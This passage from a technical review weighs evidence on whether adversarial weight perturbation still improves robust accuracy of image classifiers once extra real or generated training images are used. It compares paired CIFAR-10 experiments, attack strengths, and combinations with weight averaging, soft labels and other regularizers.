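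They then tried a million generated images from each of three models trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set: DDPM, a diffusion model; BigGAN, a generative adversarial network; and VDVAE, a variational autoencoder. Only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting. The others probably failed because they lacked variety. In the nearest-neighbour comparison, 78% of BigGAN images and 88% of VDVAE images lay closest to another image from the same model, against 58% for DDPM. Robust overfitting can therefore persist even with a million generated images if they are too repetitive, and AWP might still help in that case.

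Wang and colleagues varied the number of images generated with EDM, a newer diffusion model. For each number, they trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs and compared the best and last checkpoints under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
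| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

The drop shrinks steadily and is gone by 500,000 images, ten times the size of the original training set. Any benefit AWP gets from preventing a late decline should be gone by then too.

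Beyond that point, accuracy seems to be limited instead by how well the network has learned its training set. Going from 500,000 images to 50 million raised the best accuracy by less than two points, which Wang's group attributed to the network being too small to use them all. Robust training accuracy fell as they added images. With 20 million images and a larger batch size, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. AWP makes the training set even harder to learn, so it could plausibly do harm in a short run on a great many images.

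### Room for a gain after overfitting stops

One reason to expect the two gains to add is that a gap between training and test robustness can remain after robust overfitting stops. In the experiment by Stutz and colleagues, early stopping did not help the network trained with unlabelled images, so the network showed no visible overfitting. It was still 5.7 points more robust on training images than on test images.

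If AWP closed that remaining gap entirely without lowering robust training accuracy, robust test accuracy would rise by 5.7 points, which is a rough ceiling on the gain. AWP would probably lower training accuracy, though. In the same set of experiments without added data, it reduced the gap by 40.9 points, of which 32.4 came from lower robust training accuracy and 8.5 from higher robust test accuracy. At the same ratio, closing a 5.7-point gap would raise robust test accuracy by a little over one point. The ratio may differ with added data, since a network that never memorized its training set has less memorization to lose, but it makes a small gain a more reasonable expectation than a large one.

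On the original images, Wu, Xia and Wang found that AWP also raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, where early stopping had already removed the effect of overfitting, from 52.79% to 55.39% under 20-step PGD. Stutz's group measured a gain of only one percentage point, which is within their sampling error. If the larger figure is right, part of the gain is unrelated to robust overfitting and could remain when overfitting disappears.

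Researchers have credited weight averaging, like AWP, with finding flatter solutions. In the runs by Rebuffi and colleagues with 500,000 external images, averaging still raised robust accuracy after the added data had stopped the late decline. Their explanation is that averaging acts like combining several networks, and works best when those networks are all good. That explanation doesn't apply to AWP, which trains a single set of weights and never combines checkpoints, so the result shows only that a technique associated with flatness can stay useful without overfitting.

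### How closely flatness tracks robustness

Much of the reasoning on both sides assumes that a flatter loss landscape means a more robust network. Across the models that Stutz and colleagues trained, adversarial test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness but only 0.54 with worst-case flatness, which AWP is designed to improve. They note that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the size of the weight change and so harder to compare between methods, which may explain part of the difference.

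A more basic challenge comes from Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference. They derive a formula for the sharpness of the loss in a network's last layer. For an image with features φ, last-layer weights w and predicted class probabilities $p_j$, it is

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\varphi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

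The sum is close to zero whenever the network is nearly certain of its answer, so the loss is flat around confident predictions, whether they are right or wrong. Walter's group measured sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack on an ordinary ResNet-18. Sharpness peaked at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The final adversarial example was in a very flat region where the network was confidently wrong.

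In another experiment they multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. This scales all the class scores equally, so the highest score stays the highest and every adversarial example remains adversarial. The loss nevertheless became much flatter around the images as the factor grew. Judging robustness by this flatness would therefore suggest a large improvement even though robustness hadn't changed.

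Walter and colleagues also claim that flatness guarantees robustness within a small neighbourhood of each image. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in the proof. The proof drops the slope of the loss on the grounds that it is zero at a minimum. But training brings only the average slope over all examples to zero, and the slopes for individual examples can cancel out without being zero themselves. In Opazo's counterexample, the loss rises by more than 210 times what the published formula allows. On five CIFAR-10 ResNets, the missing slope term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term that the proof kept, for a 0.1% change in the length of an image's features. Opazo's corrected bound includes both terms, so flatness by itself doesn't guarantee even local robustness.

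This criticism does not directly refute AWP. Walter's group studied normally trained networks, and their measure concerns the last layer and the loss at single images, whereas AWP flattens the adversarial loss over a whole batch with respect to every layer. But the criticism does weaken two inferences about networks trained with added data. Such a network may be as flat as one trained with AWP and still benefit from AWP. And if AWP makes the network flatter, that is not evidence of higher robust accuracy.

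### Overfitting on ImageNet despite synthetic data

The training curves that favour overlap come from CIFAR-10, and there is at least one counterexample on a larger dataset. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on ImageNet with synthetic images, scaling up both the data and the models. They observed that the loss began to oscillate and that this led to adversarial overfitting. After changing the training procedure to counter it, they reached 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet-1K.

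Oscillation alone would not be worrying. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) describes the same behaviour on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial loss falls smoothly while the landscape grows sharper, then starts to oscillate when the sharpness does, but still falls over longer periods. The overfitting is the evidence against a general rule that synthetic data eliminate it.

Scale may be part of the explanation. The 500,000 images that sufficed for CIFAR-10 were ten times its training set, and the same ratio for ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training images, would require nearly 13 million. Whatever the cause, a developer working on a large dataset can't assume that added images make AWP unnecessary. AWP might not have fixed this overfitting, though, since an unstable loss may call for a change in the learning rate instead.

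### Three predictions

If AWP and added data provide the same benefit, their gains should overlap, and the AWP gain should shrink as more images are added. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, it should be close to zero with about 500,000 or more varied added images, because robust overfitting disappears at that point. The interaction between AWP and added data would then be negative and about as large as the AWP gain on the original images. The comparison has to use the best checkpoints, because added data also removes the late decline in robust accuracy, which would count as overlap at the final checkpoints. Repetitive images, such as BigGAN's, should reduce the AWP gain much less than the same number of diffusion images.

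**Addition.** If AWP improves generalization in a way that more images do not, its gain should be about as large with a million added images as with none, so the interaction should be near zero. The gap between robust training and test accuracy should also narrow without an equal fall in robust training accuracy. If the gain shrinks but stays clearly above zero, that would mean the benefits overlap only partly.

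**Dependence on model size.** A small network can't fit a large pool of images even without AWP, so making the task harder should help it little or hurt it. A larger network fits more of the pool, has a larger gap between training and test robustness, and can better cope with the harder task. With the pool and the number of epochs held fixed, the AWP gain should therefore be larger for a WRN-70-16 than for a WRN-28-10, and possibly negative for the smaller one. Rebuffi and colleagues found this pattern when they used external images with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. It lowered robust accuracy in the smaller network and raised it in the larger. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) emphasize in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robustness depends on model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic data together,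 so the size of the pool has to stay fixed. If the gain were the same at both model sizes, limited capacity could not explain any overlap.

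## Paired tests with real extra images

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, by Wu, Xia and Wang, reported the first training runs that test how much AWP adds once a network has extra images. It compared five existing training methods with and without AWP on CIFAR-10. Three of the methods use only the original images: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, whose loss puts extra weight on images that the network misclassifies. The other two, pre-training on ImageNet and robust self-training (RST), use extra real images. Because RST trains with the TRADES loss, the results for TRADES and RST together cover training with AWP alone, extra data alone, both, and neither.

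### The benchmark results

| Training method | Extra images | Network | Clean, no AWP | Clean, AWP | Robust, no AWP | Robust, AWP | AWP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | None | WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% | +1.44 |
| TRADES | None | WRN-34-10 | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% | +3.09 |
| MART | None | WRN-34-10 | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% | +3.13 |
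| Pre-training | ImageNet, beforehand | WRN-28-10 | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% | +2.47 |
| RST | 500,000, throughout | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% | +0.52 |

AWP raised robust accuracy with every method, but by far the least with RST. The RST network gained 0.52 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.44 points of clean accuracy, the largest loss among the methods. A developer might get a similar tradeoff without AWP by raising β, the TRADES setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness.

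The interaction between AWP and the RST images is

$$(60.05-59.53)-(56.17-53.08)=0.52-3.09=-2.57\ \text{points}.$$

TRADES alone reaches 53.08%. Adding the extra images raises this by 6.45 points, and adding AWP instead raises it by 3.09. Using both raises it by 6.97 points, which is 2.57 less than the 9.54-point sum of the separate gains. AWP therefore adds only 0.52 points to a network already trained with the extra images, while the images still add 3.88 points to a network already trained with AWP.

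### Whether a ceiling explains the smaller gain

A more robust network has fewer errors left to remove, so AWP could gain fewer points on it even if the benefits of AWP and the extra images did not overlap. Comparing the share of errors removed accounts for this. Without AWP, the TRADES network fails on 46.92% of the test images under attack, and AWP removes 6.6% of those failures. The RST network fails on 40.47%, and AWP removes only 1.3% of them. If AWP had removed 6.6% of the RST network's failures, the gain would have been about 2.7 points. The smaller number of remaining errors explains about 0.4 points of the 2.57-point difference between the two gains.

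Clean accuracy explains much more. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network also gets the unaltered version right, so the AWP gain has exactly two parts:

$$\text{AWP gain}=(\text{rise in clean accuracy})+(\text{fall in the share of images lost to attack}).$$

An image is "lost to attack" if the network classifies it correctly until an attacker alters it. With TRADES, AWP raised clean accuracy by 0.71 points and reduced the share of images lost to attack by 2.38 points. With RST, it reduced the share lost by nearly as much, 1.96 points, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.44 points. The difference between the two changes in clean accuracy accounts for 2.15 of the 2.57 points separating the gains in robust accuracy.

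The RST network's drop in clean accuracy fits the idea that weight perturbation makes a large training set too hard to learn. The network was smaller than the TRADES network and had eleven times as many images to fit. Size alone can't explain the drop, because the pre-trained network was equally small and its clean accuracy rose. Wu's group used γ = 0.005 for every method in the table, and the RST network might have lost less clean accuracy with a smaller value.

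### Why pre-training kept its gain

Pre-training also uses extra real images, yet AWP added 2.47 points to it, probably because those images are no longer used during training on CIFAR-10. Wu's group fine-tuned the pre-trained network for 50 epochs on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, at a low learning rate. The network could therefore still memorize the CIFAR-10 images, and AWP could still help prevent that. In RST, by contrast, half of every batch consists of added images until training ends.

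Pre-training followed by plain adversarial training is best compared with plain adversarial training from scratch, where the AWP gain was 1.44 points. By that comparison, pre-training did not reduce the AWP gain. It may have increased it, but the one-point difference is hard to interpret because the network sizes and training schedules differ. Longer fine-tuning could also account for some of the 2.47-point gain, since the baseline's robust accuracy matches that of the network released by Hendrycks and colleagues, who fine-tuned for only five epochs.

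### How fair the comparison is

Each AWP gain compares two networks of the same size, but the interaction compares gains from a WRN-34-10 and a WRN-28-10. Results from Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that this size difference matters little. Without added data, their WRN-28-10 reached 54.44% and their WRN-34-10 reached 55.13%. CutMix augmentation raised these figures by 3.06 and 2.96 points, respectively. AWP might depend more on network size than CutMix does, but six extra layers are unlikely to explain a 2.57-point interaction.

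The baselines are a bigger concern because they are probably the original authors' networks, not newly trained ones. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers tested with AutoAttack, lists the original networks at 53.08% for TRADES, 54.92% for pre-training and 59.53% for RST. Wu's group report the same figures for their baselines, and newly trained networks would be unlikely to match all three to two decimal places. Wu's group also describe their results as a comparison with the leaderboard. A footnote explains that the plain adversarial training figure is for a WRN-34-10, whereas the leaderboard has a WRN-34-20.

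If so, the networks with and without AWP may differ in other ways too. Wu's group describe a learning rate that drops in steps, but they say Carmon and colleagues, who developed RST, used one that falls smoothly. Some clean accuracies also differ between Wu's group and RobustBench. For TRADES, Wu's group give 84.65% and RobustBench gives 84.92%. For pre-training, the figures are 87.89% and 87.11%. The clean and robust figures in those two rows therefore probably come from different networks. With the RobustBench figure for TRADES, 0.44 points of its AWP gain would come from clean accuracy and 2.65 from resistance to attack. Clean accuracy would then account for 1.88 points of the interaction, which is still most of it.

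RobustBench also notes that the TRADES network was tested with an attack limit of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. This slightly weaker attack raises the baseline's measured accuracy by about 0.4 points if accuracy falls linearly as the limit grows. The true AWP gain for TRADES would then be nearer 3.5 points, and the overlap with added data slightly larger. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) gives RST's training limit as 0.031, whereas Carmon and colleagues give 8/255, but a difference of about 1% should have very little effect.

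### Checkpoint selection and run-to-run variation

For each method and each attack, Wu's group reported the highest accuracy that any checkpoint reached, so the decline in robust accuracy late in training does not inflate the overlap. This choice matters because, when they trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on the original images, AWP raised the last checkpoint's accuracy under 20-step PGD by 10.3 points but the best checkpoint's by only 2.6.

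Picking the best checkpoint on the test set usually overstates its accuracy slightly, because it selects the highest of many noisy measurements. The bias mostly cancels if both networks in a pair go through the same selection, but it favours AWP if the baseline is a single released network. Rebuffi's group avoided this bias by choosing checkpoints on 1,024 separate validation images.

An AWP gain of 0.52 points is also small enough for chance to matter. Wu's group ran each experiment five times and omitted the standard deviations because all were below 0.40 points. If both RST figures are five-run averages, their difference has a standard error of at most 0.25 points, about half the gain. If the baseline is a single network, the standard error could be as high as 0.44, and chance could easily produce a gain of 0.52. Rebuffi and colleagues found a similar spread of ±0.39 points among their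 ten networks without added data, though ten more that they trained with CutMix varied by only ±0.24.

The interaction is much harder to dismiss as noise. Even if all four figures came from single runs with a standard deviation of 0.40, its uncertainty would be 0.8 points, less than a third of the measured 2.57. So the AWP gain almost certainly shrank with RST, but these results alone can't establish that any of it remained.

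### A second test with new baselines

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, mainly to test their own variant of AWP. Their baselines differ from the RobustBench figures and come with error ranges, so they evidently trained new networks. AWP raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 52.64 ± 0.07% to 55.32 ± 0.05%, a gain of 2.68 points. It raised that of RST from 59.71 ± 0.10% to 59.80 ± 0.08%, a gain of 0.09 points.

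The interaction is −2.59 points, close to the −2.57 from the earlier test. If the ranges are standard deviations, the uncertainty is about 0.15 points for the interaction and 0.13 for the gain with RST. The gain with RST is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.52-point gain that Wu's group found looks more like a result of chance or an unmatched baseline than a reliable benefit.

AWP again lowered clean accuracy, taking the RST network from 89.88% to 88.01%, or 1.87 points. It also reduced the share of images lost to attack by 1.96 points, the same reduction as in the earlier test, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With TRADES, AWP raised clean accuracy by 0.13 points and reduced the share lost to attack by 2.55 points.

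Yu's group argue that AWP works mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, but that it also reduces network capacity. This would explain a gain near zero with RST, where the added images have already prevented overfitting and AWP still reduces capacity. It doesn't fully explain the gain with TRADES, because that comparison used the best checkpoints, from before much overfitting had set in. The unexplained part of that gain also seems to have disappeared when the network had 500,000 more images.

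The second test removes the doubt about borrowed baselines, but other doubts remain. Yu's group used the same two network sizes and again reported the best checkpoints. They used the original papers' settings for their baselines and did not search for a perturbation size that suited RST. The result is good evidence that AWP at its usual setting adds almost nothing to this recipe, though a smaller perturbation might still help.

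### Why weaker attacks give a more favourable picture

Both groups tested their networks with several attacks, and the measured benefit of AWP depends heavily on the attack. The table below shows how much adding AWP changes accuracy, in percentage points. The 2020 columns are from Wu's group and the 2022 columns are from Yu's.

| Attack | TRADES, 2020 | RST, 2020 | TRADES, 2022 | RST, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
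| None (clean accuracy) | +0.71 | −1.44 | +0.13 | −1.87 |
| FGSM | +2.17 | −1.66 | +1.79 | −2.08 |
| PGD-20 | +2.94 | +1.13 | +3.15 | +1.27 |
| PGD-100 | +3.05 | +1.36 | +3.20 | +1.42 |
| C&W | +2.87 | +1.15 | +2.25 | −0.59 |
| SPSA | +2.75 | +1.12 | Not tested | Not tested |
| AutoAttack | +3.09 | +0.52 | +2.68 | +0.09 |

FGSM takes a single gradient step, C&W iteratively tries to push a wrong class's score above the correct one, and SPSA estimates gradients by querying the network. AWP's gain is smaller with RST than with TRADES under every attack, so the overlap doesn't depend on the choice of attack, though its apparent size does. Under PGD-20, AWP's gain with RST is about 40% of its gain with TRADES. Under AutoAttack, it is 17% in the earlier test and 3% in the later one.

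Most of the PGD gain with RST therefore disappears under stronger attacks. In the 2020 test, RST's accuracy rose by 1.13 points under PGD-20 but by less than half as much under AutoAttack. In the 2022 test, nearly all of the 1.27-point gain disappeared. The C&W results are less clear, because AWP raised accuracy in the first test but lowered it by 0.59 points in the second, a loss close to that test's reported variation.

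PGD can be far more misleading than this. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, changing only the random seed. With β = 3 and batches of 256, seven of ten runs developed gradient masking, meaning the loss around an image was so jagged that PGD couldn't follow the gradient to the many adversarial examples nearby. One such network scored 28.7% under ten-step PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. A normal run scored 24.4% and 20.3%, so PGD ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

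All ten runs with AWP at γ = 0.005 developed the fault, although AWP had seemed a natural remedy because it flattens the loss landscape. They averaged 31.8% under PGD and 16.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 24.4% and 20.1% for the stable runs without AWP. AWP therefore appears to gain 7.4 points under PGD but loses 3.9 under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack average was still 3.3 points higher than that of the faulty runs without AWP. Li and colleagues suggest that AWP flattens the landscape in general but leaves small rugged areas, which are enough to mislead PGD.

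The CIFAR-10 tests above probably don't have this problem. Li's group found masking in one of six CIFAR-10 runs at β = 1, and in none of the six at β = 3 or the six at β = 6. Another sign of masking is that attacks that don't rely on the network's gradients succeed more often than PGD. Wu's network, trained with RST and AWP, scored 68.7% under SPSA and 63.7% under PGD-20, so SPSA succeeded less often. The gain is more likely smaller under AutoAttack because PGD is generally a weaker attack. Even so, a PGD result on its own is poor evidence that AWP helps a network trained with added data.

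### Other results with the same kind of data

Later work with RST's 500,000 images mostly compares new methods with published scores, so it doesn't provide another paired test of AWP. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, which gives some training images more weight than others, took its comparison figures from the AutoAttack leaderboard. Its RST variant scored 59.64% at the slightly easier limit of 0.031, only 0.11 points above RST itself. In *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) combined RST with a penalty on how far predictions can differ within the permitted distance of an image. They compared the result with the 60.04% that RobustBench lists for RST with AWP.

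RST is also no longer a strong baseline. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with the TRADES loss and 500,000 images from the same collection, and reached 63.05% robust accuracy without AWP. That is 3.5 points above RST and 3.0 above RST with AWP, even though they tested against another attack in addition to AutoAttack. Their recipe used weight averaging, a different activation function, a larger share of added images and a longer training run. Both paired tests therefore added AWP to a recipe that gained much less robustness from the external images than later recipes did.

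## Tests alongside weight averaging, image augmentation and softened labels

The stronger recipes that came after RST use weight averaging, and some add heavier image augmentation or softened labels. These techniques also reduce robust overfitting or its effects, so they could provide part of AWP's benefit even without added images. Several groups have combined AWP with them on the original images. None of those tests varied both AWP and the training data, but other experiments show how weight averaging and CutMix performed once data were added.

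### Softened labels

Adversarial training normally uses hard labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) argue in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* that hard labels make the network overconfident about attacked images and lead it to memorize labels, which causes robust overfitting. Their method, Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), mixes the hard label with the predictions of a copy of the network whose weights are the running average used in weight averaging.

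For an unaltered image x, the averaged copy gives the class probabilities

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{\bar w}(x)/T\big),$$

where $f_{\bar w}(x)$ are its class scores and a higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even. The new label is

$$\lambda_x\,p+(1-\lambda_x)\,\mathbf 1_y,\qquad \lambda_x=\lambda-\big(\max_c p_c-p_y\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1_y$ is the hard label, $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, and the program clips $\lambda_x$ to between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the copy rates a picture of a cat as 50% cat and 30% dog. The new label is then 65% cat and 21% dog. If the copy gets the picture wrong, with 50% for dog and 30% for cat, $\lambda_x$ falls to 0.5 and the label becomes 65% cat and 25% dog. The correct class always keeps the highest probability.

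The program uses the new label both to attack the image and to update the weights. On CIFAR-10, T falls from 2.5 to 2 during training and λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, because the copy's predictions become more reliable as it learns. With a ResNet-18, ADR raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint from 48.81% to 50.38% and cut the later decline from 5.6 points to 3.2. It also flattened the weight loss landscape without perturbing any weights, so its effect may partly overlap with that of AWP.

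The ablation covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. Every network in the table below uses plain adversarial training and weight averaging, and AWP uses γ = 0.005.

| Dataset | Network | No AWP | AWP | AWP gain | ADR, no AWP | ADR, AWP | AWP gain with ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 49.93% | 50.72% | +0.79 | 50.85% | 51.18% | +0.33 |
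| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 53.97% | 55.01% | +1.04 | 54.10% | 55.26% | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 26.27% | 27.36% | +1.09 | 27.51% | 28.50% | +0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 30.22% | 30.73% | +0.51 | 30.46% | 31.60% | +1.14 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 19.30% | 19.58% | +0.28 | 20.23% | 20.12% | −0.11 |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-34-10 | 22.77% | 23.22% | +0.45 | 23.01% | 23.33% | +0.32 |

AWP adds an average of 0.69 points without ADR and 0.64 with it, so the two benefits add up almost in full. The interaction ranges from −0.46 to +0.63 points across individual rows, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance if each figure comes from a single run. The drop from 20.23% to 20.12% on Tiny ImageNet is too small to be evidence that AWP does harm there.

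Clean accuracy changed much more. On the two CIFAR datasets, AWP raised the clean accuracy of the WRN-34-10 by 3.1 to 4.8 points, with or without ADR. The choice of checkpoint may be the reason. Wu, Wang and Chen kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. Where robust overfitting is severe, that checkpoint comes early in training, before the network has finished learning to classify unaltered images. They credit ADR with moving the best checkpoint later, and AWP probably does the same. Added data also move it later, so AWP may add little clean accuracy to a network trained with them.

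In Wu, Wang and Chen's timings, AWP lengthened an epoch by about 13% and ADR by 2% to 4%. They conclude that ADR gives a similar improvement for less computing. This holds for the ResNet-18, where adding ADR to weight averaging gained 1.03 points on average and adding AWP gained 0.72. On the WRN-34-10, ADR gained only 0.20 and AWP 0.67, though they had not retuned ADR's settings for the larger network.

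### ADR with the TRADES loss

Combining ADR and AWP worked less well when Wu, Wang and Chen repeated the ablation on the ResNet-18 with the TRADES loss, again with weight averaging.

| Dataset | No AWP | AWP | AWP gain | ADR, no AWP | ADR, AWP | AWP gain with ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.10% | 51.25% | +0.15 | 51.28% | 50.59% | −0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.61% | 26.54% | +0.93 | 27.11% | 27.63% | +0.52 |
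| Tiny ImageNet | 17.69% | 17.66% | −0.03 | 19.17% | 19.48% | +0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, adding ADR to a network that already used weight averaging and AWP lowered its robust accuracy from 51.25% to 50.59%. Wu, Wang and Chen suggest that ADR had become redundant because TRADES already compares the network's predictions for the attacked image with its predictions for the original, which act as soft labels, and weight averaging and AWP smooth the network further. They think soft labels still carry useful information about which classes resemble each other when there are 100 or 200 classes.

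Redundancy between AWP and the other methods would explain a gain of zero better than a loss. Adding AWP to TRADES, averaging and ADR on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 1.85 points but reduced the share of images lost to attack by only 1.16, so robust accuracy fell. Both figures also fell when AWP was added to RST. Too much regularization can therefore make AWP lower robust accuracy even without added data. A smaller γ might have avoided the loss, but the ablation used only one value.

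### Penalizing correlated weights

Second-Order Statistics Optimization (S2O), from Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), is closer to AWP in its theory, since both draw on a PAC-Bayes bound. Earlier proofs of such bounds usually assume that the random noise is independent across weights. Jin and colleagues allow it to be correlated, and derive a bound on robust error that gets lower as the correlations get weaker. They therefore add a penalty on correlation to the training loss.

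Computing the correlations directly is impractical, since the matrix for a layer 1,000 units wide would take up several terabytes. Instead, they use a standard approximation in which the noise depends on the curvature of the loss, and keep only the part that comes from the layer's inputs. Let a be the vector of inputs to a layer, and let M be the inverse of the average of $aa^{\top}$ over the batch. The penalty is built from the scaled matrix

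$$A_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}}{\sqrt{M_{ii}M_{jj}}},$$

whose diagonal entries are all 1. The training loss becomes

$$J+\alpha\big(\|A_{\text{clean}}\|_F^2+\|A_{\text{attacked}}\|_F^2\big),$$

where J is the original adversarial loss, the two matrices come from the unaltered and the attacked images, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Since the diagonal is fixed, the penalty can fall only if the off-diagonal entries shrink. To save time, S2O applies the penalty to the last layer alone, which still adds about 20% to the training time. AWP changes where the program computes the gradient, and S2O changes the loss itself, so it is easy to run both.

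Jin and colleagues trained with TRADES on the original images and reported results for all four combinations of using or omitting AWP and another regularizer.

| Dataset and network | Neither | AWP | S2O | Both | AWP gain | AWP gain with S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.6% | 51.7% | 49.5% | 52.4% | +3.1 | +2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.7% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 55.9% | +3.5 | +1.8 |
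| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 26.9% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 29.9% | +1.6 | +2.3 |

AWP improved robustness in every test, and by more than S2O did. On the ResNet-18 the two gains were almost additive, and on CIFAR-100 the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. With the WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, however, S2O halved the gain from AWP, and the network with both methods was 0.3 points less robust than the one with AWP alone.

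That exception does not appear under 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The same network scored 59.67% with AWP alone and 61.12% with both AWP and S2O, and AWP's gain was almost the same with S2O (2.78 points) as without it (2.85 points). The two methods' gains therefore appear to add fully under PGD, but they overlap by 1.7 points under AutoAttack.

The strength of the penalty may be part of the reason. In a separate test on a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, α = 0.05 raised robust accuracy from 47.1% to 48.5%, but α = 0.3, the default that Jin and colleagues used with TRADES, lowered it to 46.5%. α = 0.3 also gave the smallest gap between training and test accuracy under PGD, 5.1 points instead of 9.6, so the setting that generalized best was not the most robust, as with AWP at γ = 0.02.

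### Heavier augmentation, and averaging on top of AWP

Addepalli and colleagues' augmentation method, Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training (DAJAT), trains on lightly and heavily altered copies of each image. The light copies are cropped or flipped, and the heavy ones also go through AutoAugment, which changes colours, contrast and shape. AutoAugment lowers robust accuracy when used alone in adversarial training, because its images look too different from the test images. DAJAT avoids this problem by using separate batch normalization layers, which rescale the values inside the network, for light and heavy copies. Only the layers for light copies are used at test time. DAJAT also penalizes the network for giving different predictions for copies of the same image.

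Addepalli and colleagues built DAJAT on TRADES with AWP, and their results show that more varied images can help a network that already has AWP. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without weight averaging, adding the heavily augmented copies and the penalty raised accuracy under GAMA from 50.07% to 51.45%, with three runs each and a standard deviation below 0.1. GAMA is a gradient-based attack that usually gives accuracies within half a point of AutoAttack's. The gain was far larger on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with fewer training images than CIFAR-10. The full DAJAT recipe reached 62.31% there under AutoAttack, against 56.89% for TRADES with AWP and weight averaging.

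These results don't isolate AWP's contribution, because every run in DAJAT's ablations uses it. Addepalli and colleagues did vary γ in one experiment, in which they continued training a partly trained WRN-34-10 with single-step attacks, which often lead to gradient masking. A larger γ delayed the masking and slightly improved performance. But AWP didn't prevent masking altogether. With two-step attacks at a fixed limit, a WRN-34-10 trained with AWP fell from 54.76% at its best checkpoint to 44.87% at the last.

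The DAJAT baselines give better evidence about weight averaging, which on average did not improve robust accuracy when added to TRADES with AWP. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 49.87% to 49.67% on a ResNet-18 and rose from 55.69% to 55.87% on a WRN-34-10. On CIFAR-100, it rose by 0.22 and 0.05 points on the same two networks, and on ImageNette it fell by 0.51 points.

Wu, Wang and Chen found that, without AWP, averaging improved TRADES with a ResNet-18 by 1.00 point on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100. If AWP reduces the gain from averaging by about a point, averaging must reduce the gain from AWP by the same amount, because the combined result doesn't depend on which technique is added first. This calculation combines runs from two groups with different schedules, but it fits the other results. With TRADES and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AWP added 3.1 points in tests by Jin and colleagues,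 who mention no averaging, and 0.15 points in the ADR tests, which used it. The accuracies with AWP were similar, at 51.7% and 51.25%, so most of the difference in gain comes from the accuracies without AWP, which were 48.6% and 51.10%. Averaging accounts for one of the 2.5 points between those two.

This matters for the tests with real extra images, where the interaction was about −2.6 points. That figure depends on AWP gaining around three points on the original images. With weight averaging and a stronger baseline, AWP may add only one point or less, and added data can't reduce the gain by more than that amount unless AWP becomes harmful.

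### Weight averaging and CutMix after adding data

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports a gain from weight averaging of 1.41 points on the original CIFAR-10 images and 0.73 points with additional unlabelled images. The extra images therefore reduced the gain by 0.68 points, or about half.

Rebuffi and colleagues expected weight averaging to help more when robust accuracy holds steady late in training. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), a revised version of part of their work, adds that averaging by itself doesn't stop overfitting. The earlier, better weights gradually count for less in the running average, so the averaged network gets worse too.

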